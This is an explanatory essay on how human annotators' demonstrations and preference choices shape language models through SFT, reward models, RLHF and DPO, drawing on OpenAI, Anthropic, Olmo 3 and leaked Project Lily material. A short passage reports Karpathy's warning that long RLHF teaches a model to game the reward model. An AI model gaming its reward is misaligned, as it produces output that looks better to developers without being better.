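# Human feedback and the attribution of language model outputs to annotators

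## How human judgements are used to train a language model

Companies that build chat assistants pay people, called annotators, to write sample answers to questions and to judge which of several machine-written answers is best. The companies then train language models on these answers and judgements. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token from the tokens so far and repeats that step to produce a whole answer, as Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). Nearly every well-known assistant is trained using annotators' work, which raises the question of how much of a given answer comes from them.

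On 29 November 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also led AI work at Tesla, responded to a proposal to ask an AI how to run the government. He described language models as "trained basically by imitation on data from human labelers" and wrote that people who "ask an AI" should think of it as asking "the average data labeler" on the internet (post reproduced in Willison, 2024). *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, published by The Decoder, quotes him comparing this to asking "Mary from Ohio", who would get $10 and 30 minutes to research the question and would have to follow the company's 100-page instructions.

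The full text, which Tencent News reposted with some replies, contains two caveats. The first is that companies hire skilled annotators in fields such as code, mathematics and creative writing, so the user is in effect asking a programmer or a mathematician. Karpathy added that physicians write and check medical answers, and that the mathematician Terence Tao has contributed training data, though this does not bring a model up to Tao's level. The second is that the claim "is not 100% true when reinforcement learning is involved". In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Karpathy also gave a testable version of his claim, writing that the model returns at once roughly what its annotation team would return an hour later if it received the same question.

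### One prompt through training

Karpathy's example was a request for the top ten sights in Amsterdam. A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, continues this prompt as a document might. It may produce a list, a string of similar search phrases about Rotterdam and Utrecht, or the start of a hotel advertisement. The model has already learned the facts about canals and museums, but it has no strong tendency to answer the request.

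Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that tendency. In Karpathy's telling, an annotator spends about 20 minutes with Google and TripAdvisor and writes a list of ten sights. This is a demonstration, and the training raises the probability of each of its tokens in turn by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the annotator's answer, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. This stage is accurately called "imitation" because the annotator's own words are the target.

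One reader objected to Karpathy that annotators cannot write a list for every city. He agreed, but said that the model learns the form and the kind of sight to include from the lists they do write, and for other cities fills in places from its pretraining text. He still held that "the human labeler programs the answer" through the statistics of the sights in the demonstrations. Another reader asked whether the model would ever answer that opinions differ if 100 annotators wrote that a "Gropy" is blue and 100 wrote that it is yellow. Karpathy said it would not, and would instead answer blue half the time and yellow half the time. This follows from the formula for this stage of training, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A third reader pointed out that real assistants constantly call questions "debated". The thread's explanation was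 that the companies' instructions tell annotators to write such sentences. If so, someone other than the annotators chose the phrase.

Writing good answers is slow, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Karpathy made the same point by saying that most people can pick the best of five poems more easily than they can write one. Developers therefore have the SFT model generate two answers to the Amsterdam prompt and ask an annotator to choose between them. Suppose answer A groups the sights by neighbourhood, answer B is a bare list, and the annotator picks A. The record of this preference comparison contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The annotator made a single choice and wrote neither answer.

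To learn from many such choices, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

The left side is the chance that an annotator prefers A to B for prompt $x$. Here $r$ is the reward of an answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the chance, so a reward has meaning only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

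A reward model is a second network that estimates these scores. Developers often start it as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. They then adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, and a pair that it ranks confidently the wrong way adds a great deal. No symbol in the formula stands for who made the choice, how long they hesitated or why they chose as they did. Where a dataset pools the work of many annotators, this procedure fits one set of scores to all of them.

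The fit also assumes that the choices express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or made up a preference on the spot from cues in the wording. When they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two feedback datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Any cut in the number of annotators would flip some verdicts, so inconsistent answers may not account for the whole figure. Even so, a reward model is fitted to considered judgements and random choices alike, because it cannot distinguish between them.

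Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the usual sense, is the next step. The developer has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to solve

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

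The first term is the average reward of the answers $y$ that the model being trained gives to prompts from a collection $\mathcal{D}$. The second term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the starting model, which is normally the SFT model. That distance is measured by $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new model gives. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start is about 0.23 reward points. The balance between the two terms mathematically determines how far the model moves, but the way the annotators' differing tastes combine depends on the earlier step, in which the developer fitted the reward model to their choices.

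Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was fitted on, and because the language model can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Karpathy was harsher in August 2024. In a post that Willison (2024) also copied, he called the reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to what raters seem to like, and he warned that a long run of RLHF teaches the language model to game the reward model. For the Amsterdam list, this could mean more and more headings and cheerful adjectives without a better choice of sights.

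Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues worked out what the best solution of the RLHF objective looks like and used it to rewrite the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Up to an amount that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward of an answer equals $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. That common amount cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count, and this leaves a loss that a developer can apply directly to the recorded comparisons:

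$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both values of $s_\theta$ are zero and the implied chance of the annotator's choice is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the list by neighbourhood and halves that of the bare list, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implied chance rises only to about 53%, so the pair continues to change the model. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

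*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as making more direct use of preference data than RLHF, because it uses each comparison to update the language model's own parameters. In RLHF, the comparisons train a reward model, which then scores thousands of outputs that no annotator has seen. Connecting one annotator's choice with a later answer therefore also requires accounting for the reward model.

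### What shapes an answer besides annotators' choices

Most of what a model can output comes from its pretraining text. A reader told Karpathy that people who deny the moon landing probably dominate online discussion of it, but that assistants do not deny it. Karpathy replied that the denials are still somewhere in the network, and that fine-tuning has adapted the model to respond like the kind of person who would reject them. On this account, annotators select among things the model already learned in pretraining.

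Guidelines are the developer's written instructions to annotators, such as Mary from Ohio's 100 pages. Developers also use written criteria in training in other ways. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the criteria for the Chinese model GLM-5's chat and role-play data include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. Companies often document such practices only in part, according to the survey.

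In AI feedback, a model replaces the human annotator. In an early form, a person wrote a short rubric and a language model made the comparisons. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the feedback as biased wherever the model's probability of preferring one answer differs from the human probability for the same pair. This definition treats the human choice as the standard, which Ghafouri and colleagues would not accept without checking the choice itself.

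Automatic checks produce a reward without a person judging the answer. A program runs the model's code against tests, compares a result with the known solution, or passes a proof to a proof checker, and the outcome is used as the reward. People still choose the problems and write the tests.

This last source has grown since Karpathy made his claim. In August 2024 he wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. In his review of 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, he called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training. In a longer excerpt at hsu.cy (2025), he describes SFT and RLHF as "relatively thin/short stages" and says that training on verifiable rewards ran far longer and used computing power originally meant for pretraining. His caveat about reinforcement learning therefore covers much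 more of the process now than when he wrote it. Computing time is a poor measure of influence, though, since by his own account the thin stage of fine-tuning turned a predictor of web pages into an assistant.

### How a current pipeline divides the work

Few developers publish enough to show the division of labour. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) it released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) adds the sizes of some of the datasets. The 7-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained in the following stages.

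| Stage | Material | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including web text and academic PDFs | The text itself |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge | The text itself, including instruction data and reasoning traces |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | The text itself |
| SFT | Synthetic examples with long reasoning traces | Demonstrations |
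| DPO | About 200,000 pairs | Contrasts built by a recipe called delta learning |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Mainly automatic checks |

No stage in this outline relies on new comparisons of answers by annotators. Training for the Instruct model, which answers without writing out its reasoning, uses about 260,000 pairs of answers, including some that a GPT model judged. OpenAI trained its GPT assistants partly on annotators' choices, so Olmo 3 may well indirectly reflect the preferences of people the Allen Institute never hired.

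Ettinger and colleagues depart from the textbook sequence in two ways. They deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining, so their base model has already been trained on material that resembles demonstrations and is not a clean baseline for comparing the model before and after feedback. They also omit the Kullback-Leibler penalty from the reinforcement learning stage, which is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to zero in the RLHF objective, so nothing in the objective keeps the model near its starting point.

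Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with about 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training, in which the team ran each stage several times. Ettinger and colleagues also trained RL-Zero versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. In the mathematics and code versions, the model's gains after the base stage come from checks on its answers, so Karpathy's picture of imitation hardly applies to the reinforcement learning stage.

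DeepSeek, a Chinese company, divides the work differently. As it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it first trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. For tasks that a program cannot easily check, the company uses data guided by written rubrics and a reward model that is itself generative. It then merges more than ten of these specialists into one student model by minimising

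$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist number $i$ of $N$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The distance is the same one as in the RLHF objective, with another job. In RLHF it holds the model near its starting point, and here it draws the student towards its teachers, on text that the student itself has generated. During this merging step the student trains on other models' probabilities. An annotator's judgement can reach it only if a specialist absorbed that judgement first.

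### Three questions under one word

Suppose the Amsterdam list includes a museum that closed last year. Attributing the mistake to annotators could mean that their feedback caused it, that the list is their statement, or that they are responsible for it. Karpathy's post does not keep these meanings separate. "The human labeler programs the answer" is a claim about causes, "you're asking a human data labeler" is about who is speaking, and his warning about questions of government is about whose judgement people should rely on.

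The causal question is whether the museum would have been on the list if certain demonstrations or comparisons had been different or absent. They may have affected the layout of the list but not the inclusion of the museum, which the model could have learned about from guidebooks. Finding out requires access to the training data, which Olmo 3's developers offer to anyone but most companies do not.

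Whether the list is the annotator's statement depends on the annotator's role in writing or choosing it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence about some matter of fact or value, or have authority of their own to decide how the system should behave. Much of the early work fits the first role. One OpenAI team set out to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and for InstructGPT the company favoured annotators who agreed with its researchers. An annotator in that position resembles a junior employee who drafts a letter for someone else to sign, so the statement may be the company's even if the words are the annotator's.

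Responsibility depends on who could have foreseen the mistake, who could have prevented it and what duties they had taken on, so neither answer alone settles it. An annotator paid for 30 minutes' research on a sample list may have had little ability to foresee or prevent the mistake, and few duties relating to it, even if that list did put the closed museum into the answer. If a developer trains only against automatic checks, there are no annotators to blame, but somebody is still responsible for what the model tells the visitor.

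## How feedback is collected, by whom and under what instructions

A developer can collect human judgement on the Amsterdam list in several ways. An annotator can write the list, correct one that a model wrote, choose between two, rank several, score them, criticise them in words or check them against written criteria. The developer can also count how many users click a thumbs up. Each method records a different part of what the person thought, and the developer can train only on what it records.

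### What each method records

A demonstration records the most, since the file holds every word the annotator wrote, but it doesn't show which words mattered to them. One annotator may put the Rijksmuseum first in a list of sights after careful thought and another because Google did, and their texts look the same. An edit shows more about what mattered, because the difference between the model's draft and the corrected version marks what the annotator objected to. If the annotator deletes a closed museum from a list of ten sights, the objection is clear, but they may have left the other nine because they approved of them or because they ran out of time.

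A preference comparison carries at most one bit of information. If an annotator picks a list organised by neighbourhood that includes a closed museum, the choice does not show whether they overlooked the museum or noticed it and valued the layout more. Ranking provides more information from the same reading, because ordering $K$ answers implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise choices. An annotator who ranks four lists therefore supplies six comparisons. These are not independent, since one person made them all in one sitting. The ranking also does not show how much better the best list was than the next.

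Scores on a scale, say from 1 to 7, can show how far apart answers are in quality. They can also show that the annotator found every answer poor, which a choice or a ranking hides. But people use scales differently, and one annotator's 5 may be another's 4. A developer who pools raw scores mixes differences in the annotators' strictness with differences in the quality of the answers.

A written critique can give the reason for a judgement, for example that a museum mentioned in the answer closed last year. The usual reward-model loss can't use a reason directly, so the developer has to convert the critique into a number, a corrected answer or a new rule. A rubric lists the reasons in advance. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recounts that in 2022 Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked annotators whether answers broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice.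 Their data show which rule an answer broke but omit any fault that no rule covers.

A thumbs up costs a developer almost nothing to collect and comes from the person who wanted the answer. But only some users click, and a click includes no second answer for comparison and no reason for the rating. Developers also mix their sources. After a GPT-4o update went wrong, OpenAI published an explanation, quoted by Willison, that describes fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" and then using reward signals "from a variety of sources". Someone who has only the finished model cannot separate the effects of these sources.

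### OpenAI's protocols from 2019 to 2022

OpenAI first tried human feedback on language models with narrow writing tasks. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a team there used annotators from Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The researchers explained each task with written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. The annotators picked the best of four texts, and their choices matched the researchers' 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries, compared with 25% expected by chance. Even people who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent disagreed a good deal, which made it hard for Scale to check quality. The team also called it "perilous" to have the same group of annotators train a model and then evaluate it, because training can reward the model for exploiting quirks in how they label.

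For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI had annotators compare summaries two at a time. The annotators agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons in the training data, against 50% for random choices. The researchers agreed among themselves little more often, on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and reached about 95% only where they had discussed the comparisons. Taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement rates brought no improvement.

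A small calculation helps to interpret these figures. Suppose that every pair has a better summary and that each annotator independently picks it with probability $p$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

which gives $p \approx 0.83$. If the researchers are equally reliable, a majority of three annotators should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the 77% that the team observed. So the data fit a single standard plus random error. They fit equally well if nobody makes any errors and, on each pair, 83% of people sincerely prefer one summary and 17% the other. An agreement rate alone cannot distinguish a mistake from a difference in taste.

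*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI extended the method to general requests to produce InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired 40 annotators using a screening test. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared these judgements with their own. Agreement below 75% counted against an applicant but did not rule them out. Applicants also wrote sample responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored, and assessed their own ability to recognise sensitive speech about different groups.

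At first the annotators wrote prompts as well as answers, because GPT-3's users seldom phrased their requests as instructions. Most later prompts came from customers who tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's test page, with at most 200 per account. Of the customer prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% asked for generated text and 11.2% for brainstorming, so much of the annotators' work involved requests with no single correct answer.

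The 40 annotators wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for about 33,000. If they had shared the work evenly, each would have written about 325 answers and ranked outputs for about 825 prompts. OpenAI used another 31,000 customer prompts only for reinforcement learning, and no annotator judged the answers to them.

Annotators who passed a screening test and supplied training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and used none of its work for training. Members of this held-out group agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, so the screened group was not visibly more uniform.

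The held-out annotators' ratings partly addressed the 2019 concern about circular evaluation. These annotators preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training annotators did, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the habits of 40 people. But GPT-3 was a weak baseline: the largest InstructGPT model beat the GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and a gap that large can hide many smaller differences in taste between annotators. The held-out group also came through the same vendors, so the test gives little information about people those vendors would not have recruited.

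In a passage quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning those of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They did not claim to represent a broader group. In its public account of the work, OpenAI also lists its customers and the preferences implicit in its usage policies as influences, and says that this mixture does not guarantee a match with the preferences of any broader group.

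### Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset

Anthropic gave its annotators much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose not to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let annotators interpret the words "as they see fit". The annotators held open-ended conversations with a model and saw two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to elicit harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one.

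These choices are easy to misread without the instructions. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which summarised the same collection eight months later, describes annotators as labelling the more helpful or the more harmless reply, although for harmlessness they had picked the more harmful one. Because each conversation continued from the worse reply, the harmlessness data contained a lot of bad behaviour, which Bai and colleagues thought was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". They also found that a reward model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the same annotator could push a model in opposite directions depending on the task.

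Anthropic chose its main annotators for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. It did not filter them by how often they agreed with one another or with the researchers, although it banned a few whose work was very poor. The team hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. But roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each, compared with 2.5% each if InstructGPT's annotators had split their work evenly. Leaving the terms undefined may therefore have given a few people's interpretations a good deal of weight.

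These annotators wrote no example answers for the model to imitate. Bai and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning alone, after a step called context distillation that they compare to prompting. The annotators wrote the human side of the conversations in the dataset and influenced the model's replies through their choices. In the last phase, Anthropic retrained its models about once a week and gave the annotators the new versions, so they judged replies that earlier feedback had already changed. Removing one person's early choices would, in principle, alter the replies that everyone saw later.

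Anthropic hired professional writers to write conversations featuring a high-quality assistant, and annotators preferred the trained model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this for real tasks. The result bears on Karpathy's claim that a model returns roughly what its annotation team would write. It also fits his remark that choosing a good answer is easier than writing one, since annotators who only choose can steer a model to replies they could not have written.

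In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness and had a model judge harmlessness by principles the researchers chose. Where developers still used human annotators, it became common to screen them by agreement. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives two standard criteria, agreement between annotators and agreement with experts, and says that developers use the second to keep only annotators who often agree with the experts.

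Stricter selection does not remove disagreement. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers gave a qualifying task to 50 native English speakers with university degrees and kept 16, paying them $16 an hour. To pass, an annotator had to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Human agreement was still only 67% overall, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the kind of task. These annotators evaluated models rather than training them, but the problem is the same. A test made of easy pairs can screen out careless annotators, but it doesn't measure whether people agree about hard pairs.

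### Project Lily

Companies publish less about their current protocols, so much of the detail comes from leaks. The news site 404 Media obtained instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts from an OpenAI programme known internally as Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that the programme employs hundreds of annotators to read what people have typed into ChatGPT. For each task, an annotator reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with a whole conversation and a summary of the user's past ChatGPT use. The annotator then summarises what the user wants, and rates and critiques a set of answers from ChatGPT.

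The ratings run from 1 to 7, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which relays more of the 404 Media report. Together, the steps record more than a preference comparison does. If an annotator gives every answer a 2, the summary can help a checker tell whether the answers were bad or the annotator misunderstood the request, and the critique may explain the rating.

The instruction guides call for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". They also specify that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter or agree with the user when doing so makes its answers less accurate, and to use fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language. ChatGPT should not describe itself as human. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the model may write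 "I found some information" but may not write "I know what that's like" or claim experience as a chef.

Under such guidelines, a score is partly OpenAI's judgement, because an annotator who enjoys friendly answers full of emojis must still mark them down. The annotator still decides how much warmth is "appropriately warm" and where warmth turns into flattery. One annotator told Cox that the guidelines often change and have at times contradicted one another. If so, a 5 from one month may not mean the same as a 5 from another, and anyone interpreting an old score needs the guidelines that applied at the time.

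Annotators flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. Tom's Hardware takes this as a sign that other teams check the facts. An annotator on Project Lily could give the Amsterdam list a 6 without finding out that one of its museums had closed.

Crossing Hurdles recruits some of these annotators for OpenAI, and Mercor, an AI-training company, handles their pay. Project Lily is only part of the work, since one internal document that Cox obtained later mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. The account of Project Lily comes from leaked documents and a source who works with the prompts, so it is good evidence of what OpenAI asked for but weaker evidence of how closely thousands of people follow the rules.

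### Annotators who use AI, guess or run out of time

Some annotators use AI despite rules against it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three annotators on OpenAI projects. All three said that people who review other annotators' work must not use AI to do it, and two said that companies had dismissed people for using it. One admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that colleagues use AI "all the time". Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

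An internal guide bars reviewers from using AI, including Grammarly and machine translation, for their own comments, and from using detection software, which it describes as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished very quickly, and they must not tell the annotator what made them suspicious. These methods work best on written critiques, because an annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on that answer leaves no text to examine.

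The interviews do not show how often annotators submit a model's judgements as their own. Dismissals include only the people whom reviewers caught or wrongly suspected, and three annotators are too few to represent a workforce of thousands. If the practice is common, some of what a company regards as human feedback comes from an AI model that the company did not choose. Tracing such a judgement to the person who submitted it does not identify the model that produced it.

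A fourth annotator, who has worked on models for several companies, said they sometimes chose at random without paying attention, and at other times deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. This annotator may have had opinions but submitted choices that concealed or reversed them, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues attribute inconsistent choices to people who have no real opinion.

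Other annotators have reason to hurry because of their working conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 in-depth interviews, conducted by the union's Alphabet Workers branch and the advocacy group TechEquity. In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those given an average estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Karpathy's imagined annotator had 30 minutes to research an answer. An annotator with too little time has to leave something out, and may well skip checking whether a museum is still open.

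The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. These terms reward people for accepting whatever task appears and finishing it within the time limit. Terms vary widely across the industry. One annotator on Project Lily reported earning more than $50 an hour but still described guidelines that contradicted one another.

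The union has an interest in these findings, because it organises such workers and the report calls for collective bargaining. The respondents also include people who rate search results for Google, so the figures cover more than the training of language models. With 160 respondents, the survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how widespread they are. It did not compare rushed labels with unrushed ones, so the claim that short deadlines lead to worse data relies on the workers' own judgement.

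### Extension, evidence and authority

The protocols differ in how carefully companies ran them, and they also imply different reasons why an annotator's judgement should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, describes three roles for annotators, which differ in what a designer should do after disagreeing with an annotator. In the extension role, the annotator only stands in for the designers, so a designer who disagrees can overrule the judgement. In the evidence role, the annotator knows something that the designer may not, and it would be irrational to ignore it. In the authority role, the annotators have the standing to decide, so the designer should comply even while believing them wrong.

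Evidence can be about facts, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne treats the two kinds separately because they need different annotators and different checks.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own answers | Usually one verdict per item |
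| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators can help | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement, and not against the designers' answers | The share of people who gave each answer |
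| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement, and not against the designers' answers | By whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Suppose that six of nine annotators call an answer harmful and three do not. Under extension, a designer can treat the three as noise or decide that the six misunderstood the policy. If harm is a matter of fact and each annotator independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of nine is right about 90% of the time, so there is good reason to accept the majority's label. If the question is what the community thinks, about two-thirds of people object, and recording only "harmful" discards what the developer wanted to know. Under authority, the majority may decide, unless fairness requires giving more weight to a minority that the answer affects most.

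The 90% figure assumes that the annotators judge independently. If all nine put the question to the same chatbot, their votes provide little more evidence than a single vote. Undisclosed AI use is therefore especially damaging to the evidence role. Under extension, it could be harmless if the chatbot happened to judge as the designers would. Under authority, it defeats the purpose, because the public did not choose the chatbot to represent it.

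Coyne classifies InstructGPT and the two earlier OpenAI projects as extension, because the researchers set the standard annotators had to apply. Coyne classifies Anthropic's dataset as evidence, because the company did not define the terms, did not select for agreement and appealed to the wisdom of the crowd. Project Lily, which Coyne does not discuss, had detailed rules on emojis and self-description that are typical of extension. Mercor described the same kind of work in terms that fit evidence when it told 404 Media that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement".

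Neither of the 2022 protocols fits its type perfectly. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that is sensitive for different groups, which would matter most if it wanted to learn from them. Anthropic kept a Slack channel for hard cases, through which researchers' views could influence judgements that the company valued for their independence. Coyne calls this self-defeat, because one part of a procedure undermines the purpose of another. Vague instructions cause a related problem. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and one could reasonably have applied company policy, another a private sense of harm, and a third a guess at public opinion. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain the low agreement rates in the field. That is plausible, but it isn't needed to explain why OpenAI's researchers, who presumably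 knew their own policy, disagreed with one another on up to a third of summaries.

Some roles cannot be combined. A company cannot select annotators for agreement with its staff, overrule them when they differ and still claim that they decide on the public's behalf. Evidence and authority can be combined, and Coyne compares the mixture to a jury, whose verdict binds people both because it tends to be right and because random selection is fair. The choice between roles should depend on the question. Coyne would use evidence for factual accuracy, the community's views for offensiveness, authority for political controversies, and extension for matters of style, where a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product sounds. By this standard, OpenAI was entitled to tell Project Lily's annotators its preferences on emojis, but it would have a weaker case for dictating which political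 questions ChatGPT should decline to answer.

### Asking the public

None of the protocols so far gave annotators authority in this sense, since none drew a random or representative sample of the people who would live with the results. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Saffron Huang and colleagues tried to do so, but involved the public at an earlier stage. They asked an outside group, chosen to be representative, to supply the principles that a model then used to judge answers. Coyne reads this as a mixture of authority and evidence, in which the AI extends the public group's judgement instead of the designers'. Participants have more say over the general rule than annotators on Project Lily do, but less over any particular answer, because the model interprets the rule each time.

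Mitchell Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning for classifiers of toxic comments. Their method models every annotator in the dataset separately, and whoever uses the classifier decides which people or groups should determine the result, and in what proportion. The same set of labels can therefore produce different verdicts for different juries, and the choice of jury can be inspected. A standard reward model doesn't allow this because it has one set of scores for everybody. Jury learning still leaves a good deal of power with the person who picks the jury.

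A representative sample can also lose its influence after recruitment. Coyne gives the example of a developer who recruits a diverse group to learn about different kinds of harm and then averages the answers, or who removes outliers that turn out to be a minority with its own view. The recruitment records would not reveal this, so someone would have to examine how the developer combined the answers to find out whether the minority's judgements reached the model.

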